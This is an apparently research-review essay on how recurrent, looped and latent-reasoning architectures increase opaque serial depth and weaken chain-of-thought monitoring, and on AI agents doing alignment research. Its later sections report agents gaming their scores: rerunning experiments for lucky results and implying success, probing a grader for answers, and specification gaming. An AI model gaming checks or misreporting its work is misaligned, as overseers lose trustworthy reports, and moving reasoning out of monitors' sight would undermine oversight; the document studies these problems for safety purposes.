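The theorem concerns very long inputs, and the swap puzzle makes the limit look tighter than it is. Two swaps in a row amount to one rearrangement, so a network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20, which might fit into 60 layers. Planning is probably a better example of a task that forces a model to write out its reasoning. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) cites a result that, if widely believed conjectures hold, even circuits whose depth grows slowly with the input can't solve a standard planning problem.

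### Linear recurrence adds less than it seems to

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proved that Mamba and an earlier state-space model, S4, have almost the same limit as transformers, even though they have a recurrent state that looks suited to tracking the balls. Mamba multiplies each number in its state separately. After many tokens, the state is a sum of products of ordinary numbers, and a circuit of constant depth can compute these sums and products. In experiments, transformers, S4 and Mamba failed to learn the rearrangement task with a fixed number of layers, while a simple nonlinear recurrent network learned it with one layer.

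Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal also found a small change that removes the limit, which is to let each token choose a full matrix that mixes the entries of the state. The delta rule can provide such a matrix if its erasing strength $\beta$ can reach 2, as in the Olmo hybrid. With the key $k=(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ and nothing new to write, the update multiplies the state by

$$I-2kk^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

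which swaps two stored entries. With $\beta=1$, the same key would replace both entries with their average, and the model would lose track of which ball was where. The state can be very small. According to *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), $n-1$ numbers are enough to track $n$ objects when every move is certain. If the moves are uncertain, storing a probability for every arrangement takes $n!$ numbers, which is 120 for five objects and about 3.6 million for ten.

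Some delta-rule models can therefore follow sequences internally that a transformer would eventually have to write out. The added depth is modest, because linear updates combine in pairs just as swaps do, so a thousand of them take about 10 rounds of matrix multiplication. A classical recurrent network can't use this shortcut and has to perform the thousand updates one at a time.

The recurrent layers in today's leading hybrids are all linear, largely because linear layers can train in parallel. Current chips have therefore accidentally helped chain-of-thought monitoring, because the designs that run well on them can't do much sequential reasoning without writing it down.

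### Counting the hidden steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this argument into a measurement called opaque serial depth. They break a model's computation into simple operations with at most two inputs and mark the points that people can read, usually the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between readable points. Adding $n$ numbers counts as about $\log_2 n$ steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs.

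Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters has a calculated depth of at most $11{,}322+20\log_2 T$ for a text of $T$ tokens, or 11,662 at the model's maximum length. Doubling the text raises this bound by 20 steps. The version with 1 billion parameters has a depth of at most 4,490. These are upper bounds because finding the shallowest circuit that does the same job is impractical.

The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a point as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, and if developers haven't since added new kinds of output or made the model treat the tokens as another kind of data. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens, they estimate

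$$\text{depth}\approx L\,(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17)$$

With 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 100,000 tokens, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920 steps. Doubling the vectors' width adds only 240 steps, while doubling the layers adds 4,920. Developers have mostly made models better at long problems by letting them write more, and depth in open models has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000.

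The table shows how other designs would change the same 60-layer model, as estimated with their formula. The figure for classical recurrence assumes 12 steps per update.

| Design | Longest hidden chain |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 4,920 |
| Mamba or delta-rule layers | Moderately longer |
| The same layers run four times per token | 19,680 |
| Classical recurrence over 100,000 tokens | About 1.2 million |
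| 1,000 steps of latent reasoning | 4.9 million |

Kimi K3, whose recurrent layers use a form of the delta rule, has noticeably more depth per layer than standard transformers, which Sheffield and colleagues call somewhat concerning. But DeepSeek V4-Pro also scores high, even though it has no recurrent layers. Sheffield and colleagues attribute its score to a flaw in their measure, which counts long chains of operations even when they do very little computation. A model may do much less sequential work than its depth allows.

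### Running the same layers again

A looped model increases depth by passing each token through the same layers several times. It repeats its layers within one token and still uses attention to move information between tokens, unlike a classical recurrent network. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice, which takes about as much computation as 44 separate layers but needs half as many layer weights.

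Ouro, from ByteDance, takes this further. Its larger version has 2.6 billion parameters and runs 48 layers four times, for 192 layer applications per token. A small gate learns when to stop. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) gives the objective for the first stage of training, which developers minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t} p(t\mid x)\,\mathcal{L}^{(t)}-\beta H(p)$$

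Here $\mathcal{L}^{(t)}$ is the model's prediction error after loop $t$, and $p(t\mid x)$ is the probability that the gate stops there on input $x$. The entropy $H(p)$ is larger when the gate spreads its probability over several stopping points, so the last term discourages it from settling on one too early. A second stage freezes the rest of the model and trains the gate on how much one more loop would help.

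*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that its Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, match ordinary models with up to 12 billion across many benchmarks. Controlled experiments suggested that looping helps a model use stored knowledge but doesn't increase how much it can store. Comparing models by size overstates the benefit of looping, though, because four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take roughly as much computation as one pass through 10 billion. The main saving is in memory.

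Raschka describes a fairer comparison from September 2026, called SMELT, which matched looped and ordinary models on computation per token, parameters and cache size. Looping reduced the training computation needed to reach a given prediction error by an estimated 6.8% to 18%. That saving is enough to give developers a commercial reason to use looping.

It is less clear how far looping can go. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) tested a four-layer model with up to 12 loops and found that accuracy followed a simple scaling law. It also argues that a looped model can simulate a chain of thought internally. A 2025 model by Geiping and colleagues had 3.5 billion parameters and four shared layers between two initial and two final ones. Users can choose the number of loops, and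 at 64 loops the model applies 260 layers to each token. According to Raschka, its score on a common-sense test levelled off after about eight loops, while mathematics and programming benefited from more loops.

A looped model with a fixed number of loops can still do only a limited number of sequential steps per token. Geiping and colleagues also proposed sharing the KV cache between loops, which weakens that limit because an early loop on one token can then read results from a late loop on the previous token without those results passing through text. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that the chain of hidden steps then grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Two models with the same number of loops can therefore differ enormously in depth if only one of them shares its cache between loops.

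### Reasoning without words

Other designs don't require the model to write out its reasoning at all. In COCONUT, a method from Meta, the model feeds its final internal vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. A thousand such steps make the hidden computation a thousand times deeper. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that such models might not need to put any of their thoughts into words, and recommended that developers consider this before adopting a new architecture.

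Researchers have continued to build models that reason at least partly in vectors instead of text. The full-bandwidth transformer, from August 2026, writes ordinary tokens but also passes its final vector from each token to the next. Raschka reports that a version with 1 billion parameters wrote shorter reasoning on mathematics problems with equal or better accuracy, but its reasoning was no longer shorter after it learned to follow instructions. The same month, the company Pathway published BDH-CQ, which reasons in vectors. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports the researchers' claim that BDH-CQ costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. Pathway tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, so the results are weak evidence about general reasoning in language.

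These designs bring back the sequential training bottleneck of classical recurrent networks, since each token's input depends on the previous token's final vector. Looping is easier to adopt because all positions can still be processed in parallel within each loop.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. Safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). According to Fortune (2026), several OpenAI researchers criticised the report for causing undue alarm and said the company had limited its use of the technique. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said Astra's computational depth was within a factor of two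 of GPT-4's, but did not confirm that the model uses recurrent depth.

OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The cause is unknown.

Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses some looping but doubts that this hides much reasoning. More capable models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they write less whatever their architecture. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, needs about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, yet few people conclude that Sol is much harder to understand. Sheffield and colleagues take the architectural explanation more seriously. They point out that earlier OpenAI models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. Even doubling the depth would equal years of ordinary growth.

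Raschka is right that 22 layers run twice are no deeper than 44 separate ones. But the comparison between Luna and Sol doesn't remove the concern, because a monitor has less to read when a model does more of a task within each token, whether through more loops, more layers or better training. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". One reason he gives is that better pretraining has made models much smarter without written reasoning. Another is that reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise. Keeping the transformer wouldn't solve either problem.

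### An incomplete record

A transformer's written reasoning is an incomplete account of what the model does, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. They note that some harmful actions may need so little reasoning that the model doesn't have to write any of it down. The architecture guarantees only that information for a long enough task passes through the tokens. People can usually understand those tokens because models learned from human text, but training that rewards only correct answers may make them harder to understand.

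*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes two of the properties that written reasoning can lack. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A deeper architecture mainly threatens coverage, because it lets a model leave out more steps, while training can damage both properties.

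By design, opaque serial depth does not measure most of this. Under the definition Sheffield and colleagues use, a transformer's score stays low even if its written reasoning turns into gibberish during training. They accept this because the definition lets developers calculate depth from a design before training, when the design is still easy to change. They recommend reporting depth alongside direct tests of how well monitors work.

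### Could people read latent reasoning instead?

Researchers can sometimes read latent reasoning. Taufeeque and colleagues read planned routes from the state of their Sokoban network, which also loops its layers. Ouro's training objective includes the prediction error after every loop, so each loop has to produce a usable guess at the next token, and a researcher can decode that guess and see where it changes. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* reports that these intermediate traces agree with the model's final outputs better than a written chain of thought does. Agreement with the output is a limited test, though, because a series of guesses at one word shows when the model settled on it but gives little indication of why.

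Pachocki hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that have direct access to a network's activations. Sheffield and colleagues support such work, but they doubt it can fully replace written reasoning and expect it to become less effective as models grow.

DiffusionGemma, a Google text diffusion model, passes internal vectors from one refinement step to the next along with the draft tokens. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that if nobody can interpret what passes between the steps, the model's opaque serial depth is up to 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 transformer. If people can interpret it, the depth falls to 23,571, only 1.1 times the transformer's. Google DeepMind researchers argue that they can often use mechanistic interpretability to work out what the vectors represent.

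## What would automated alignment research inherit, and could it catch up?

People have done most of the work of adapting interpretability tools to new architectures, but AI agents could take over much of it. In automated alignment research, AI systems propose, run or interpret experiments. The models behind these agents were trained on a literature that is mostly about transformers, so the agents might look only for the kinds of results it reports. But they also work quickly and cheaply, so they might catch up soon after an architecture changes.

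### How well do AI agents do research?

Agents do best when somebody else has chosen the problem and a program can score the answer. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they write code. The model under test described an experiment, a fixed coding agent ran it, and the model decided what to try next. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and took the best expert attempt on each of eight tasks as the baseline. Their main measure compares how much computing each side needs to reach the same score:

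$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{\text{GPU hours the expert needed}}{\text{GPU hours the model needed}}$$

A model that takes 20 hours to match an expert's 40 hours of work has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. It attempted seven of the eight tasks and refused the other. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems and designed them to give quick feedback, so the test doesn't show whether a model would pick a neglected problem on its own.

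Agents did much worse when they had to invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU hours to develop a new post-training technique. Epoch compared the results with SDPO, a recent human technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen SDPO. Sol apparently reused older methods and achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both agents reran nearly identical training until chance produced a better score, then implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded.

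Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably read the SDPO paper during training but didn't match it. Astra came closest with a partial reimplementation, while Fable 5.1 tried the technique and abandoned it after several negative experiments. This is relevant to whether agents could catch up after a change of architecture, because porting a tool also requires making someone else's idea work.

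Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a less restricted test. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed. The agents did all the engineering without help, which most of the researchers' collaborators had not expected, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

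The agents mostly failed through poor judgement. The one studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found none worked, and concluded that no internal signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". An agent could make the same mistake with a recurrent model by trying a few familiar probes on its state and reporting that the state holds nothing useful.

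Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Opus 4.8 is also no longer among the strongest models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has tested agents on alignment problems directly. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student 4 billion. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

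$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{score with correct labels}-\text{weak teacher's score}}$$

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked. If the weak teacher scored 60% and a student trained on correct labels would have scored 80%, a PGR of 0.97 would mean that the student trained by the weak teacher scored 79.4%.

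The agents had developed their ideas on a dataset of chat preferences. Wen and colleagues tried two of these ideas on mathematics and programming. One worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried an idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the improvement of half a point was within the range of noise. They suspect they implemented it poorly, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular datasets and models. If so, an idea could also depend on features of one architecture, although this experiment did not test that.

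*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered a wider range of problems. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours. For each benchmark, the researchers measured the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another got 30% instead of the ordinary average of 50%.

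The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) of the gap. All ten beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The methods also did better on almost every automated audit, in which another model probes for bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

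For comparison, 28 experienced researchers contributed ideas, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers addressed. The agents had an advantage, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 5 could improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, closing 65% of the gap on an audit covering the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model. These are strong results for problems people already know how to measure, and Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to those problems.

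### Agents that design recurrent layers

Agents have already worked on architectures other than the transformer. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, built a system called ASI-Arch to search for better forms of linear attention, starting from DeltaNet, a model based on the delta rule. In each round, the system proposed a layer, wrote the code, trained a small model and analysed the result. It ranked designs by

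$$\text{fitness}=\tfrac{1}{3}\big[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}})+\sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}})+\text{judge}\big]$$

The first two terms measure improvement over DeltaNet in prediction error and benchmark scores, with a function $\sigma$ that limits the effect of very large changes. The third is a language model's rating of qualities such as efficiency, elegance and novelty. No term rewards a design for being easy to interpret or monitor.

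After 1,773 experiments, the system had found 105 designs that beat the earlier ones when trained at 340 million parameters. Xu and colleagues trained five of them at 1.3 billion parameters. The best scored 0.97 points above DeltaNet on average, while Mamba-2 scored 0.34 points above it. These scores slightly overstate the new designs' advantage, because all five trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed considerably more memory. Gated DeltaNet, whose relatives are used in many leading hybrids, scored 0.58 points below plain DeltaNet in the same tests, so differences of this size may not predict much about large models.

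*ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends automated search beyond architecture to training data and training algorithms. Its architecture search, too, starts from about 150 pieces of knowledge taken from 100 papers on efficient models.

Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, used a team of sixteen agents, all running GPT-6 Astra. They gave each agent a background in a different discipline, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems. Over 80 rounds, the team improved on Gated DeltaNet-2 by adding a second memory, a recurrent vector, to the usual grid. With $S_t$ for the grid and $m_t$ for the vector, the output is roughly

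$$o_t=S_t\,q_t+m_t$$

so the vector adds the same information whatever the query. Both memories together predict the value for the current key. Suppose they predict 6 and the right value is 10. The vector is updated first and might correct 1 of the missing 4, which leaves the grid to learn the other 3. An earlier version had updated the grid first, and retrieval got worse. One of the agents saw this result and reversed the order.

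At 150 million parameters, the new design raised accuracy on retrieval tests from 25.8% to 29.8%. At 1.3 billion, where all the models retrieved better, accuracy rose only from 66.9% to 67.3%, though the design also beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in every other category of test. Liu and colleagues trained both designs with equal computation, so this comparison is fairer than ASI-Arch's.

Even a modest change like the added vector can affect interpretability. A state-swap experiment that swapped only the grids between two runs would leave part of the memory behind. The correction is easy once a researcher knows that the vector exists, but an automated search could produce dozens of designs that each need a similar correction.

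### Where a focus on transformers could come from

Agents most clearly inherit ideas from the papers they learn from. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods proposed for sycophancy followed an approach from one earlier paper, and 95% of those for power seeking used preference optimisation, a standard training method. Without the literature survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 29.4%, although each condition ran only once. Xu and colleagues used a language model to trace the origin of every design idea in their search. By its classification, 51.7% came from human papers, 38.2% from the system's own earlier experiments and 10.1% from original thinking. Among the 105 best designs, the share classed as original was 6.6%.

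This shows that agents rely on dominant methods, but not that they apply transformer methods where they don't belong. For jailbreaks, the agents combined safety training with editing the direction in a model's activations that controls refusal, an idea from interpretability research on ordinary language models. This suited their target, a transformer. On a recurrent model, an agent that copied the idea might also apply the edit in the usual place, and Bosco and Srinivasan found that the best place differs between architectures. Trying several places would solve that problem. The agents also don't follow the literature rigidly, since Chen and colleagues' agents changed methods on two problems when an alternative scored better.

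Convergence may also do little harm. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how varied the agents' ideas were and how well the agents scored. But the scores came from benchmarks for known problems, which can't measure the harm from neglecting a problem that no benchmark covers.

There is less evidence about code libraries. Existing tools strongly influence human researchers' choices, and agents also build on the code around them. Wen and colleagues' agents started with helper functions and implementations of earlier methods. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents shared results and code, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap on sycophancy, down from 23.3%, again in single runs. It is conjecture that a library such as TransformerLens would keep agents working on transformers, and it may even be unlikely, because an agent can write a missing library much faster than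 a person can. Software that fails without warning is a greater risk. If it silently discards a recurrent state, for example, an agent could mistake the effect for a finding about the model.

People chose the models in these studies, and their choices show a similar pattern. Wen and colleagues used two transformers. Chen and colleagues used transformers for seven of their ten problems and Qwen3.5-2B for sycophancy, prompt injection and reward hacking. The larger Qwen3.5 models are hybrids, so this one probably is too. If it is, the agents improved a hybrid's behaviour without needing to know about its recurrent layers, because they changed its training and measured its outputs. No study appears to have tested whether agents prefer models that already have sparse autoencoders. Choosing such models would be a sensible way to save computation, and it would usually lead agents to transformers.

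Benchmarks influence what agents find. Liu and colleagues repeated their search with prediction error as the only goal. Compared with the design from the broader search, the new design was much better at predicting the last words of passages in one dataset but worse at retrieval and common-sense reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that training against a single benchmark didn't produce methods that worked elsewhere. Kirgis and colleagues list many earlier tests of research agents, most of which use fixed metrics. In one, agents improve the training code of a small transformer, and they have no reason to try a recurrent model if the rules keep the architecture fixed. However, most alignment benchmarks score only outputs, so they can be used on any language model.

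People's choice of tasks may matter most, since people set the problem in all of these studies. The evidence on how closely they should direct agents is mixed. Wen and colleagues found that nine agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few ideas, such as having the model train on its own labels, while agents with different starting directions stayed varied and scored higher. In Liu and colleagues' study, the team without disciplinary backgrounds found its best design in round 22, whereas the full team was still improving in round 68. Chen and colleagues saw no benefit from starting agents on human researchers' ideas, but their agents had all read the same literature survey, which may have mattered more.

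AI systems might eventually choose the problems as well. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers and 50% for guessing. The test measures agreement with current researchers, so a higher score wouldn't necessarily mean better judgement about neglected topics. A model trained to do well on it would learn the researchers' blind spots along with their expertise.

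A fairly simple experiment could test inheritance directly. Researchers could give agents the same open-ended task, such as finding where a model stores an instruction, on Olmo 3 and on its hybrid counterpart, and record how often the agents examine the hybrid's recurrent state without a hint. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

### The case for catching up

Even if agents inherit the focus on transformers, it might not matter for long. Porting a known tool to another architecture is a much better-defined task than the ones agents failed. The tool's purpose is known, working code exists for transformers, and there are published results to compare against. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study could rent and repair GPU machines and run hundreds of experiments, which is most of what porting requires. Agents also cost less than people. Chen and colleagues estimate that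 an agent costs roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid human researchers.

ASI-Arch provides some evidence that agents can transfer ideas between architectures. The system summarised what its best DeltaNet designs had in common as a set of rules, then applied them to three other recurrent designs. Average scores rose by 2.05 points for gated linear attention, which closely resembles DeltaNet, but by only 0.35 for Mamba-2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. Transfer may therefore be easiest between similar architectures, where it is least needed. However, the rules were for building better layers, and nobody has run an equivalent test with interpretability tools.

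Human researchers didn't find most ports very difficult either. Attention knock-out was one of the harder ones, and even it had a good version for Mamba about a year after the first crude attempt. Agents might have produced that version in days, since it follows from a short derivation. Agents can also test the code for some ports exactly. For example, when an agent expands a recurrent layer into a table of weights, the weighted inputs should add up to the layer's output, apart from rounding errors.

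The SDPO result counts against this optimism, because strong models that knew the technique still failed to reproduce its full benefit. Getting a new training method to work involves many small choices that affect the final score, so it is probably harder than porting a probe. Retraining a sparse autoencoder on an unfamiliar kind of activation might be closer in difficulty to reproducing SDPO.

A deception probe might load, train and produce scores on a hybrid model but still miss deception that depends on the recurrent state. To find out, researchers have to train hybrid test models with known bad behaviour, then measure how often the probe catches that behaviour and how often it raises false alarms. They would also need to repeat the test on long texts.

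Agents' work takes longer to validate because they sometimes cheat. Wen and colleagues' agents extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had not predicted this or any of the agents' other tricks. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable cut the training time for an image classifier from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds. People had to do substantial regrading to separate the real improvement from changes that exploited the rules.

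### Twenty methods to port

An invented example shows how much validation can limit the benefit of faster coding. Suppose developers adopt a new architecture and a safety team wants to port twenty methods. For $n$ methods, with $a$ programmers or agents who each take $c$ days to code one, and room for $k$ validations at a time that each take $v$ days, the total time is about

$$T=c\left\lceil\frac{n}{a}\right\rceil+v\left\lceil\frac{n}{k}\right\rceil$$

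The brackets round up to whole batches, and the formula assumes that validation begins once all the code is ready.

Suppose four researchers have twenty methods to code, and each method takes one researcher 10 days, so coding takes 50 days. If each validation takes 15 days and the team can run four at once, validation takes another 75 days, for a total of 125. If twenty agents instead code all the methods in one day, coding time falls by 98%, but the total falls by only 39%, to 76 days. Adding more programming agents wouldn't shorten the 75 days of validation.

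With enough capacity to validate all twenty methods at once, the team would finish in 16 days. That might require five times as many chips and test models, and either more people to check the results or agents that people trust to check one another.

The 76 days matter more when the architecture changes more often. If a change that makes all twenty methods unreliable happens every $D$ days, the share of time without a complete set of validated methods is $T/D$, capped at 100%.

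| Coding | Validation per method | Time to finish all twenty | Share of time incomplete, one change a year | Share of time incomplete, one change every 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four researchers | 15 days | 125 days | 34% | 100% |
| Twenty agents | 15 days | 76 days | 21% | 84% |
| Twenty agents | 5 days | 26 days | 7% | 29% |
| Twenty agents | 30 days | 151 days | 41% | 100% |

At 100%, the team never finishes before the next change. Faster capability research can cancel out the gains from faster porting. If agents halve both the porting time and the time between changes, the safety team is no better protected than before.

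Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect validation to speed up more slowly. Their agents could test hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour. Some serious failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and researchers may need many such runs to measure them. Capability improvements can often be tested faster. In Liu and colleagues' search, agents could check whether a new layer was better by training a small model and running standard tests.

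The example is pessimistic in some respects. Few architectural changes would make all twenty methods unreliable, and preference training and red-teaming would run without porting, though people would still want to check that they worked. The team could also validate its most important methods first and have four of them ready after 16 days.

It could also start early. Moonshot released Kimi Linear nine months before K3, its scaled-up successor, which would have left more than enough time for the 76-day port if results from the smaller model applied to the larger one. With $L$ days of notice, the gap after release shrinks to $T-L$, or to zero if $L$ exceeds $T$. However, Moonshot changed K3's attention layers again three months after its release. This change was smaller because the recurrent layers stayed the same, but it suggests that 90 days between changes isn't an absurd assumption.

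A developer can also wait to release a model until validation is finished. This replaces the period without protection with a delay of the same length, which a company in a close race may be reluctant to accept.

Researchers could also make automated searches avoid designs that are hard to monitor. The search already scores every candidate, and a design's opaque serial depth can be calculated before training, so penalizing that depth would take only a small change to a fitness formula like ASI-Arch's. The penalty would cover only one aspect of monitoring, and developers would still have to accept designs that score slightly worse on everything else.

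### What agents could port and what they might not look for

Agents could probably port most tools that read or change the residual stream, as long as the new architecture has one. Probes and steering vectors need fresh examples from the new model, and sparse autoencoders need retraining. Agents could also run the state-swap experiment on many hybrids, or extend knock-out to layers that use the delta rule. A person can describe each of these jobs in a paragraph and recognise a good result.

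Agents could also find some things that nobody had predicted. Researchers discovered Mamba's unexpected one-token delay by patching activations at different positions. An agent can repeat this kind of patching across every layer, position and memory in a model without a theory of what it will find. Such sweeps suit agents because the work takes more patience and computing than judgement. But somebody still has to include the recurrent state in the list of places to check.

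Problems without an established test are harder. An agent asked to stop a hybrid from adopting a harmful persona might train on short conversations and get an excellent score on a benchmark that contains only short conversations, without ever checking whether the recurrent state brings the persona back after a hundred thousand tokens. An agent asked to improve a monitor that reads a model's reasoning could keep retraining the monitor even if a deeper architecture had moved part of the reasoning out of the text. In both cases the agent would do what it was asked and could report real progress on its metric.

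Chen and colleagues recognise that their agents can't work on failures that nobody has measured. They propose training a model to forecast new failures from how a system was built and the problems its predecessors had. Most known predecessors are transformers, so the forecaster would have the fewest relevant examples just after a change of architecture.
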